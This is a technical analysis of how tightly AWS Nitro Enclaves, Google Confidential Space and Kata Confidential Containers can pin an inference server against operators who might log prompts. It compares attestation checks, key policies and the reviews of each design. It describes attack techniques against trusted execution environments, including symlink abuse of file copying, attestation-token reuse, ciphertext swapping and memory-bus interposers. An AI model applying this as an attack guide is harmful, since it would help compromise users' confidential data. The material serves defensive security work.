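The versions here come from Google's examples. Checking them lets a verifier reject a driver with a known flaw, but the policy must then change with every update. The lists in square brackets let the verifier accept both the old and new versions during an update. Both claims are version numbers, not hashes, so the verifier still has to trust NVIDIA about what each version contains.

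The condition is used alongside the checks on the container and the operating system, because a server that logs prompts could satisfy it as long as its GPU was properly protected.

### Several GPUs with Kata

Confidential Containers supports more types of GPU. NVIDIA's GPU Operator is a program that prepares the GPUs in a Kubernetes cluster and sets their confidential mode. NVIDIA has released version 1.0.0 of its design for combining it with Kata, and describes the design as generally available. This design uses GPU Operator 26.3.1 and Kata 3.29 and works with AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Support on Red Hat's OpenShift is still a preview.

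The design supports a single H100, H200, B200 or RTX Pro 6000 per virtual machine, or several H100s, H200s or B200s. The version 1.1.0 notes in NVIDIA's preview documentation add the B300. A server with eight H200s has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB of GPU memory, just enough for the weights of the trillion-parameter model.

If a virtual machine uses several GPUs, NVIDIA requires it to use every GPU on the host. Even when each virtual machine has only one GPU, the operator can't mix confidential and ordinary GPUs on one host.

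NVIDIA's older instructions, *Early Access*, are still online and describe a test version from late 2025 that supported only AMD processors and one GPU per container. That version used Kata 3.24.0, which has the file-copying flaw that Kata fixed in 3.29.0, so those instructions are unsuitable for a production server.

In Confidential Containers, a service called Trustee checks attestation and releases keys. When the inference server needs the key to its weights, software in the virtual machine collects evidence from both the CPU and the GPU and sends it to Trustee. A resource policy can then withhold the key if either fails the check.

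In the Early Access version, the model's owner had to configure Trustee to use NVIDIA's remote verification service, which was off by default and required a licence agreement. Attestation also switched the GPU into its ready state, but NVIDIA's sample program skipped attestation and used a kernel option to make the switch. A container can therefore run on the GPU even if nobody has checked the GPU's evidence. The model's owner can test whether Trustee checks it by setting the GPU to `devtools` mode and confirming that Trustee refuses to release the key.

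## Which design pins one inference server most tightly?

For a server that can run on CPUs, a Nitro enclave pinned by PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 lets the operator change the least. Confidential Space with its default labels comes second, because it fixes the container and its settings almost as firmly but accepts a range of operating systems. A strict Kata policy can pin the server as tightly as either, but many more things have to be right. This ranking comes from trying the same eight changes in each system.

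### The substitution test

The author publishes the inference server with `--model=model-a` and `LOG_PROMPTS=0`, and a user approves it. The operator then tries to run something different and still receive the user's prompts. The operator controls the cloud account but doesn't have the author's signing key.

The operator alters or adds something in the first six changes, but in the last two uses someone else's genuine release, either a newer kernel for the protected machine or an older version of the server that the author signed.

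The verifier's check depends on the column:

- Nitro by PCRs: PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2.
- Nitro by signer: PCR3 and PCR8, the pair that AWS recommends.
- Confidential Space, default labels: the image digest, the `STABLE` attribute and the hardware type.
- Confidential Space, overrides allowed: the same checks, but the author's labels let the operator change the command, set `LOG_PROMPTS` and mount folders at `/app/config`.
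- Kata, strict: the launch measurement and the initdata hash. The policy fixes the digest, arguments, variables and mounts, and refuses extra processes.
- Kata, permissive: the same two values, but the policy allows every request.

"Blocked" means the changed server never gets the prompts, either because the system refuses to run it or because the check fails. "Visible" means the check passes but some value in the evidence is different, so a stricter verifier could reject the change. "Invisible" means the evidence is the same with or without the change.

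| Change | Nitro by PCRs | Nitro by signer | Confidential Space, default labels | Confidential Space, overrides allowed | Kata, strict | Kata, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter one image layer | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Invisible |
| Move the tag to another image | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Invisible |
| Change `--model` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Visible | Blocked | Invisible |
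| Set `LOG_PROMPTS=1` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Visible | Blocked | Invisible |
| Mount an empty folder over `/app/config` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Invisible | Blocked | Invisible |
| Add a container or open a shell | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Invisible |
| Update the guest kernel | Blocked | Visible | Visible | Visible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Return to an older signed release | Blocked | Visible | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Invisible |

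The test starts after publication, so the tag row doesn't cover an attacker who moves the tag before the author builds the enclave. In that case the author would sign the wrong image and publish its PCR values, and both Nitro checks would pass. A user would find out only by rebuilding the enclave from the right image digest.

Nitro blocks the mount and the shell because an operator has no way to request either. Confidential Space with overrides blocks the shell only because the example image has an entrypoint. Without an entrypoint, an operator could start a shell, but it would show up in `args`.

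Mounts have their own row because they can change what a program does without changing its files. anmaxvl (2022) added mount rules to Microsoft's software for running Linux containers on Windows, explaining that an attacker who knew the workload could use a malicious mount to alter how it ran. Those rules compare each mount's source and destination exactly, with no wildcards. A strict Kata policy needs similar rules, but these protect `/app/config` only if the pod has no volume there, because the contents of volumes aren't checked.

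### The case for one hash

Every entry in the Nitro column is blocked because the kernel, the program and its settings are in one file, and the operator contributes nothing to the result. The operator does choose the enclave's memory and processor count, and whether to turn on debug mode, which sets the registers to zero. The verifier doesn't have to read labels, interpret rules or rely on a list of claims that might be incomplete.

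Confidential Space lets the operator set certain variables and blocks the dangerous ones by default. The operating system defines these variables, and the verifier accepts a class of operating system images rather than one exact image, so Google can add variables after the author has published the container. Google Cloud added in-memory mounts and an adjustable shared memory size in 2024, and extra Linux privileges in March 2025. Mounts and privileges need the author's permission, so operators couldn't use them on existing containers. But no label lets the author restrict the size of shared memory, so operators could change it even for containers published before the setting existed, without changing the image digest.

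That setting does little harm, but a future one might do more. New settings can't be added inside a pinned Nitro enclave this way, although AWS can still change the hypervisor outside it.

Operating system updates can also be larger than a kernel patch. In Google Cloud's list of images, the May 2024 image is based on build `cos-dev-117` and the next, from July, on `cos-113`. Google had moved to a different release line of its operating system, and a verifier that required only a supported image would not have detected the change.

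Nitro's registers don't cover settings the server reads from the parent instance, or weights it fetches at startup, unless its code checks or records them. A server that needs a GPU can't run in a Nitro enclave, so the remaining options in the table are Confidential Space and Kata.

### What exactness costs

Each time the author adopts a kernel patch, PCR0 and PCR1 change, so the check that blocks a tampered kernel also blocks the patched one. The patched server can't receive a prompt until every verifier has the new values.

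Between 20 January and 24 June 2026, a verifier that pinned the exact version of Google's Confidential Space and followed every release would have changed its policy five times. A Nitro author can update less often, but then the exact check keeps approving the old kernel, even if it has a known flaw.

Verifiers therefore have a reason to pin the signer instead. Blockdaemon's *Confidential Computing*, a guide for customers running the blockchain company's software in enclaves, recommends checking either PCR0 or PCR2. It warns that both require a new key policy for every new image file, and offers PCR8 as the alternative. Customers who choose PCR8 to avoid those updates fall in the second column of the table.

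How much the customer loses depends on who holds the signing key. In Blockdaemon's version, the customer generates the key, so no new program passes until the customer signs it. The main remaining risk is a rollback to a program the customer signed earlier. If the operator holds the key, the cells for an altered layer, a different model and `LOG_PROMPTS=1` change from blocked to visible.

A team can also make exact updates less painful:

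1. Build the new image and compute its PCR values.
2. Add a second statement to the key policy with the new values.
3. Replace the running enclaves.
4. Delete the old statement.

The server stays available throughout, and after step 4 the old build can no longer get the key. A policy that checks only PCR8 can't block the old build without a new certificate.

However, if an automated build system can edit the policy, anyone who takes over that system can approve a program of their choice, much as they could with a stolen signing key. Exact values then protect against rollback but not against a bad release. To protect against both, a person or an independent rebuild has to check each release before step 2.

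Busy teams will use the signer check to avoid updating PCR values every month, but that doesn't make the check any tighter. A team that can't keep up with those updates is better off with Confidential Space, which pins the exact container and lets the operator choose only among operating systems that Google still supports. The signer check lets the operator choose among the author's own old releases, including the one that leaked prompts in its error messages.

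### What a strict Kata policy needs

Judged by the table alone, strict Kata pins the server as tightly as Nitro and more tightly than Confidential Space, because its launch measurement fixes the guest kernel. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, an AMD processor can compare this measurement with an expected value as the machine starts, and stop the launch if they differ. The attestation report doesn't include the structure that contains the expected value, so a remote verifier can't rely on that comparison and has to check the measurement itself.

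For Confidential Space to reach its result, the author has to avoid permissive labels and the verifier has to test a handful of claims. The Kata column depends on all of the following:

- The launch measurement belongs to a guest whose agent enforces policies.
- The author generated the policy on a trusted computer, from the right pod specification, and reviewed it.
- The policy covers arguments, variables and mounts, and its patterns don't let through a variable that matters.
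- The server behaves safely if the host leaves out a variable or a container, or changes the contents of a volume.
- The policy refuses the requests that would undo the rest.
- The service that releases keys checks the initdata as well as the launch measurement.
- The agent and the rules have no known flaw.

Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* lists two requests besides `ExecProcessRequest` that a base policy should refuse. `ReadStreamRequest` reads the container's output, which would expose any prompts that the server prints. `SetPolicyRequest` replaces the policy. If the original policy allowed it, the host could install a permissive policy after launch and then do anything the original had blocked. The hardware evidence would not show the change, because it would still contain the approved policy's hash.

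The file-copying flaw CVE-2026-41326 shows how the conditions depend on each other. The host copies files such as Kubernetes settings into the guest. The old rule checked where each file would go, but it didn't check symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path. The host could create a link in the permitted folder that pointed to a program elsewhere, then write to that program through the link.

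The fix requires links to be relative, forbids them from pointing upwards, and keeps them out of the top level of the shared folder. These restrictions are in the rules that `genpolicy` writes. The agent's main change is to pass the policy the type of file being copied and where a link points. Updating the agent alone isn't enough, because an old policy would still check only the path. A new policy on an old agent would refuse every copy, because its rules test a field that the old agent doesn't supply.

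The author has to replace both, which changes the launch measurement and the initdata hash. The verifier then has to accept the new pair and remove the old one. Exact pinning takes more work here than on Nitro, where the same repair would change one set of registers.

Tools such as Contrast make these mistakes less likely, but someone still has to read a policy to know what it allows. Kulke notes that large policies are hard to write in Rego and can hit the size limit on pod annotations. He considers the approach workable and most of its problems manageable, but concludes that policy is "maybe not fully adequate". CNCF describes the infrastructure details that application teams have to manage in these deployments as "easy to get wrong".

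These are reasons to rank strict Kata third for a single inference server, despite its perfect column. An author with one container and fixed settings gains little by accepting the extra conditions. The order could change for a service that needs several GPUs in one machine, or several cooperating containers, which Confidential Space doesn't offer.

### The looser columns

Confidential Space with overrides allowed can pin the server more tightly than its column suggests, because a verifier can block the two visible changes by testing `args` and `env.LOG_PROMPTS`. No test can block the mount. Only the image's author can prevent it, by publishing the image without the label. A verifier that relies on an AWS policy can test neither claim, so the other two changes are invisible to it as well.

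Nitro pinned by signer is tighter than Confidential Space with the two extra tests if the user or a careful author holds the signing key, because the operator can then choose only among releases that the keyholder approved. If the operator holds the key, the Confidential Space design is clearly tighter.

A permissive Kata policy is last, because the verifier learns nothing about the server inside the machine.

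### Tight evidence can be hard to read

A Confidential Space token lists the arguments and environment variables that a container started with. A sample token from Google Cloud includes the arguments `nginx`, `-g` and `daemon off;`, and an environment variable that gives the version of the nginx web server as 1.27.0. In a token for the inference server, a change to `LOG_PROMPTS` would appear under that name.

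A Nitro document shows the same change as two unfamiliar 96-digit values, in PCR0 and PCR2. To identify the change, the verifier would have to guess it, rebuild the image and check whether the values match, and a mismatch wouldn't show how close the guess was.

The image digest in a token is as unreadable as a PCR, but it's more useful because a user with access to the registry can look up the image by its digest and get its files. PCR0 can't be looked up this way, so the user must already know which image and which version of the tools to try. Many users will instead copy the expected value from the author's website. Their check is then exact, but they are trusting the author about what the value stands for.

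Readable evidence can also give false confidence. The nginx version in the sample token is just text that somebody put in an environment variable. A modified web server could have the same text, so only the digest identifies the program.

Kata is between the two. Its evidence contains a hash, but the hashed text is a policy that a person can read. Red Hat gives a short command that extracts the initdata from a pod file and hashes it. An author who wants the inference server to request this evidence for its users has to enable that feature. According to Confidential Containers' *Features*, this takes an option on the guest kernel's command line, so it also changes the launch measurement.

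## What does each design leave to the operator and the cloud provider?

In both Nitro Enclaves and Confidential Space, the operator can stop the inference server, deprive it of resources, and see when and how much it communicates. An operator who also administers the policy that releases the keys can let a different program receive them without changing the server. The cloud provider has more power, since AWS could forge any evidence about a Nitro enclave and Google could do the same for Confidential Space on AMD SEV. On Intel TDX, Google can't forge evidence alone in the same way, but it still decides which operating systems pass verification.

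### The operator's powers

The table covers a production server. A power threatens secrecy if it could expose prompts or weights, correctness if it could make the server use the wrong program, settings or data, and availability if it could only slow or stop the service.

| Power | Nitro Enclaves | Confidential Space | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the server | Shut down the enclave | Switch off the virtual machine | Availability |
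| Control traffic | The parent carries all of it | Network routes and firewall rules | Availability, and some secrecy through timing and size |
| Set memory and processors | Yes | Yes | Availability, and on Nitro some secrecy through a shared cache |
| Choose the image | Any image file | Any container address | Correctness, if the verifier doesn't check the evidence |
| Change settings | Only those the server fetches from outside | Those the author's labels allow, and a few others | Correctness |
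| Replace stored data | Anything kept outside the enclave | Disk contents | Correctness, if the server accepts old or swapped data |
| Read output or memory use | Only in debug mode | If the labels allow it | Secrecy |

A Nitro enclave's traffic passes through vsock, a local socket that connects it only to its parent instance. Trail of Bits advises developers to assume that an attacker controls the parent's kernel. According to Google Cloud, the operator of a Confidential Space machine can route its connections through a private network and their own router. Encryption keeps the operator from reading or altering the messages, as long as the connection ends inside the protected machine and the user has tied that connection to the attestation evidence.

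The operator still sees the time, order and size of each message. If the inference server sends its answer a few words at a time, the operator can estimate the answer's length from the message sizes, and perhaps learn more. The parent can also time an enclave's responses almost as precisely as the system clock allows, so random network delays won't hide a secret that affects how long a calculation takes. Trail of Bits recommends code that takes the same time whatever the secret is, and error messages that reveal as little as possible.

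The operator's choice of processors matters for a similar reason. The Nitro Hypervisor gives an enclave only whole processor cores, all from one NUMA node (a group of cores with its own memory), and never core 0, so the parent and the enclave don't share the small caches inside a core. They may still share the L3 cache, which serves the whole node, and a parent that measured use of that cache could learn something about which memory the enclave reads. Trail of Bits calls the danger debatable. AWS treats it as minor, but recent research found such attacks feasible in public clouds. An operator can avoid the problem by giving the enclave a whole node, which is expensive. The user can't see that choice in the standard evidence, so the server would have to add it to the attestation.

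The hypervisor, not the parent, supplies the enclave's time and the random numbers it needs for its keys. An attacker who could turn back the enclave's clock could make it accept an expired certificate. When Trail of Bits turned off the hypervisor's clock source as an experiment, the enclave's clock started at 30 November 1999. Trail of Bits recommends that the server check both sources when it starts.

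### Swapping data the operator cannot read

A Nitro enclave loses all its data when it stops, and Nitro provides no built-in way to save data for the same enclave to read later. The server has to encrypt any data that must outlast the enclave and store it outside the enclave, where the operator can delete it, return an old copy, or swap one file for another.

Suppose the owner of models A and B has encrypted each model's weights with a separate data key, and has encrypted both data keys with the same KMS key. The server requests model A, but the operator supplies B's weights and B's encrypted data key. Because the enclave is approved, KMS decrypts the data key. The server then loads the wrong model, although the operator never read any weights.

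An encryption context prevents this. It is a set of labels, such as `model=model-a`, supplied at encryption, and KMS requires the same labels to decrypt. If the server always supplies `model=model-a`, KMS refuses to decrypt B's data key. As Trail of Bits points out, this works only if the server sets the context itself. An operator who could set it would change it to match the swapped file.

The server should also contain the full name of the KMS key and check that the reply came from that key. Otherwise, the operator could direct the server to a key with no protection. Permission to encrypt needs as much care as permission to decrypt, because someone who can encrypt with the right key can give the server any data they like. KMS doesn't support attestation for its `Encrypt` operation, so the key's owner can't use PCR values to limit encryption to an approved enclave. Trail of Bits advises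 owners to revoke other people's permission to encrypt after the initial setup.

An operator who sees an attestation document can also reuse it in their own requests during the five minutes in which KMS accepts it. They can't decrypt the replies, but they can pass them to the server in an unexpected order to try to confuse it. A TLS connection that starts inside the enclave prevents this too.

### Whoever edits the key policy

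A key policy lists the programs that may receive a key, and whoever can edit the list can add a program. Suppose the operator builds a second server with `LOG_PROMPTS=1`, adds its PCR0 to the policy, and starts it. Every check works as designed: the hypervisor reports the new PCR0 accurately, KMS finds it on the list, and the prompt-logging server gets the key.

The operator may not need another enclave to decrypt user data. Trail of Bits describes an insider who leaves the approved enclave alone and uses ordinary account permissions to decrypt data directly through KMS. The enclave still passes every user's attestation check, even though its keys can also be used outside it.

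Confidential Space has the same weak point in the workload identity pool, where the data owner writes the condition that a token must meet. Gazdag, Brooks and Chlopecki (2022), in *Confidential Space Security Review*, observed that much of the system's security depends on the people who build the container and configure access. Google's design keeps the protected key or data in a separate project from the workload, so the operator needn't have any control over the policy. AWS also lets an enclave use a key in another account. The model's owner should use one of these arrangements and make sure the person who manages the key can't also decrypt with it.

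If the operator has to own the key, the server can check the key's policy itself. The author puts a hash of the approved policy in the image, and before requesting the key, the server reads the current policy from KMS and checks that its hash matches. But an administrator could change the policy just after the check, and even if the policy bans edits, AWS Support can undo the ban.

Prompts are less exposed than stored data. A user who checks the evidence and encrypts a prompt with the enclave's own public key doesn't rely on the KMS policy to protect that prompt, unless the server saves the prompt or the matching private key is stored under KMS.

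### The host in a Kata deployment

Kata's host can also stop the virtual machine, limit its resources and carry its traffic. Even under a strict agent policy, the host may be able to start containers in a different order or change the contents of a volume. Whoever administers the key service's resource policy decides whether to admit another program.

The largest difference is who controls the host. Operators using Nitro Enclaves or Confidential Space rent machines and never control the hypervisor. A company that runs Confidential Containers on its own servers controls the hypervisor and has physical access to the hardware. It therefore has the powers of both the operator and the cloud provider, and only the processor protects the workload from it.

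### NCC Group's 2025 review of Confidential Space

Google hired NCC Group, a security company, to test Confidential Space on Intel TDX. Three consultants spent 34 person-days on it between 5 May and 2 June 2025. Pey and colleagues did four things:

- They tested the exchange between the virtual machine and the attestation services, using both Google's service and Intel's.
- They reviewed the configuration of the operating system.
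- They read the launcher's source code and tested the running program.
- They drew up a threat model of the whole system.

They didn't test TDX itself. They found no major vulnerability in the design or the implementation. Of their 12 findings, seven were low risk and five were informational. The seven low-risk findings were:

- The container had no user namespace of its own, a gap that non-root mode now addresses.
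- AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what each program may do, was running but had no profiles, so it limited nothing.
- Most system processes ran as root without a sandbox.
- The launcher and the program that receives experiment flags lacked common protections against memory errors.
- The kernel lacked several recommended hardening options.
- The production image still contained Python, SSH and download tools, which would help an intruder send data out.
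- The launcher didn't check whether it had really closed the attestation connection and deleted the container when it finished.

Nearly all of these would help an attacker only after a break-in. The third and fourth are worse together. The experiments program is written in C++, a language prone to memory errors, and it receives data from outside the virtual machine. An attacker who exploited an error in it would have root access and could read the container's memory. Pey and colleagues warn that someone, possibly an insider, might reach such processes from Google's control network. This risk therefore depends more on trusting Google than on trusting the operator.

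In one informational finding, the consultants showed that anyone with a copy of an attestation token can use it. They wrote a workload they could connect to from outside, copied its attestation token to their own computer, and exchanged it for a Google Cloud access token. The access token was valid for about 51 minutes and carried the permissions of the machine's service account. The consultants recommended that Google accept an attestation token only from the network address of the machine that received it.

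An approved inference server wouldn't reveal its token, and the operator has no ordinary way to read it on a production machine. The operator can read it on a debug machine, so an AWS role policy that accepts debug images would expose the data. Google's documented remedy is to require `STABLE`, but Pey and colleagues doubted that every reader would understand why the check matters. This is probably the most important point in the report for a real deployment, although it isn't one of the 12 findings.

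Gazdag and colleagues reviewed an earlier version of Confidential Space for Google in 2022, when it ran on AMD SEV. They spent 68 person-days and found no vulnerabilities in the parts they examined, but they excluded side channels and attacks by anyone with physical access to the processor. Neither review therefore provides much evidence about security against an attacker who controls the hardware.

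### What AWS could do

Because AWS controls the hardware, the hypervisor and the signing key, a malicious AWS could run a prompt-logging server and sign a document with the approved server's PCR values. It could also change the hypervisor to read an enclave's memory. Trail of Bits concludes that customers must trust AWS completely. It contrasts Nitro Enclaves with Intel SGX, an older technology for protecting single programs, where Intel holds the attestation key and a cloud provider runs the machine.

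Using KMS adds to what AWS controls. KMS keeps its main keys in tamper-resistant hardware, but Trail of Bits thinks the enclave's encrypted connection most likely ends before it reaches that hardware. In theory, an AWS insider between the end of that connection and the hardware could tamper with KMS's replies.

AWS states in its white paper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to a Nitro host, and that the hosts have no mechanism for reading a customer's memory. Staff maintain the hosts through a limited set of commands that AWS authorises and logs. NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

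This design protects well against a single rogue employee. It protects much less well against AWS acting as a company or under a government order, because AWS can change the hypervisor. No register in the attestation document covers the hypervisor, so a user can't tell whether the one currently running the enclave matches the design that NCC Group reviewed.

### What Google could do, and what Intel adds

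On AMD SEV, the measurements come from the virtual TPM, which Google runs, as it does the hypervisor, the firmware and the attestation service. Google Cloud describes these measurements as attested by software, unlike the hardware measurements from TDX or AMD's newer SEV-SNP. If Google's software reported false measurements, the processor would provide no evidence that they were false.

AMD SEV encrypts the machine's memory, which makes direct inspection useless, but it doesn't stop the hypervisor from moving encrypted memory around. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains how a hypervisor could save an encrypted page, wait for the program to update it, and then put the old page back. The program would read the old data without detecting the change. SEV and its successor SEV-ES have no defence against this. SEV-SNP prevents it by having the processor keep a table of who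 owns each page. However, Google doesn't list SEV-SNP among the hardware types for Confidential Space tokens, so a verifier who wants protection from Google should require TDX.

TDX lets the operator use Intel Trust Authority, an attestation service that Intel runs. Pey and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Intel's TDX software on the machine produces a report of MRTD and the RTMRs, the registers that cover the firmware and the software loaded after it. A key inside the processor protects the report.
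2. A separate protected program signs the report with an attestation key, which turns it into a quote that others can check.
3. Intel Trust Authority checks the signature, the chain of certificates, and whether anyone has revoked the keys.
4. It downloads a list of reference values from Google, checks Google's signature on the list, and compares the measurements with it.
5. If everything matches, it issues a token.

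Intel vouches that the hardware is genuine and that the measurements came from it, and Google vouches that those measurements match good firmware and a good operating system.

The threat model by Pey and colleagues suggests that this arrangement still depends on implicit trust in Google, although they write that it "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google". In one threat, an attacker with access to Google's list of reference values adds values for altered firmware. Intel's service would then accept a machine that leaks its data. The existing controls are the signature on the list and an audit trail, and the consultants suggest that Google also require several people to approve each change. None of these would stop Google from deliberately approving bad firmware.

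A corrupt Intel employee could make Intel's service ignore a failed check, but according to Pey and colleagues they would also need an accomplice at Google, which runs the machines. Intel's involvement makes it harder for Google to invent evidence, but Google can still choose what counts as approved.

### When the host attacks the processor

All of this assumes that the processor keeps the host out of the protected machine. Researchers have recently found several software-only attacks that break this assumption. *Mior* (2026) attacks AMD SEV-SNP by redirecting the security processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but some protections never take effect. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change the protected machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software recovers traces of a SEV-SNP machine's data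 from the processor's cache. AMD assigned this flaw CVE-2026-40671.

Intel's technology has a milder problem of the same kind. TDXRay, a research tool, lets a host trace which parts of memory a TDX machine uses, without reading the contents. These patterns can still reveal secrets if a program's reads depend on the data it is processing. In a notice about whether its own chips are affected, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes these techniques as known behaviour that SEV-SNP was never meant to prevent.

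These attacks require control of the host, so a customer of AWS or Google can't carry them out. A company that runs Kata on its own servers has that control, so the attacks matter most to users who distrust that company.

### Physical attacks on memory

A second group of attacks requires physical access to the server. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a server's memory modules and their slots.

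| Attack | Year | Memory | What the interposer does | Technologies affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Observes encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | Makes some writes disappear | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The first two attacks share a cause, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. When server processors encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values, and an attacker can put old encrypted data back. DDRop relies on a related gap, which is that the processor can't check whether the data it reads is current. Correcting the encryption would take new hardware.

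KU Leuven, where researchers developed Battering RAM, says the device costs under 50 euros. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board made from $159 worth of parts that someone could install in minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely through software. On Intel TDX, the researchers switched a protected machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. They also gave a machine of their own the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the processor issued a valid report for their machine.

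Intel and AMD both consider the 2025 physical attacks out of scope for their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position on attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on SEV-SNP and adds that AMD plans no mitigation. De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed DDRop in coordination with both companies.

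Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that such technology is supposed to protect against physical access. That is a fair comment on why people buy it, since a customer who wants protection from a cloud provider wants protection from the party that owns the building. The Confidential Computing Consortium excludes physical attacks from its definition only if they need long or invasive access to the chip. An attack using a board that takes minutes to install and never touches the chip is hard to fit into that exclusion.

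The vendors' better argument is that data centres restrict physical access, which *TEE Anchor* also says makes these attacks harder. But those restrictions would keep out very few of the attackers the Battering RAM researchers expect. According to SecurityWeek, these are rogue cloud employees, technicians, law enforcement, or people who tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

What this means for the inference server depends on whom the user already trusts:

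- **Nitro Enclaves.** The user relies on AWS's hypervisor and AWS's signature, not on memory encryption. These attacks don't forge that signature, and they give AWS no power that it didn't have already. The user does depend on AWS to keep intruders away from its servers.
- **Confidential Space.** The operator is a customer with no access to the building. Google's staff and suppliers have some, so the attacks undo much of the extra protection from Google that TDX was supposed to provide.
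- **Kata.** In a large provider's data centre, the position is similar to Confidential Space. On the operator's own servers, the operator can install the board.

Forged reports can also affect users of other machines, because users check what software is running but usually not where it runs. An attacker who has compromised one server could try to redirect users' connections to it, and the forged evidence would look valid.

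Such redirection may be easier than designers assumed. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which the user verifies a genuine server but encrypts the data for a malicious one. The affected systems include Edgeless Systems' Kata-based product Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

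*TEE Anchor* proposes adding an endorsement from the organisation that runs the machine, so a user can tell a server in a guarded data centre from one in an attacker's office. The user would then have to trust that organisation to know which machines are its own and to guard them.
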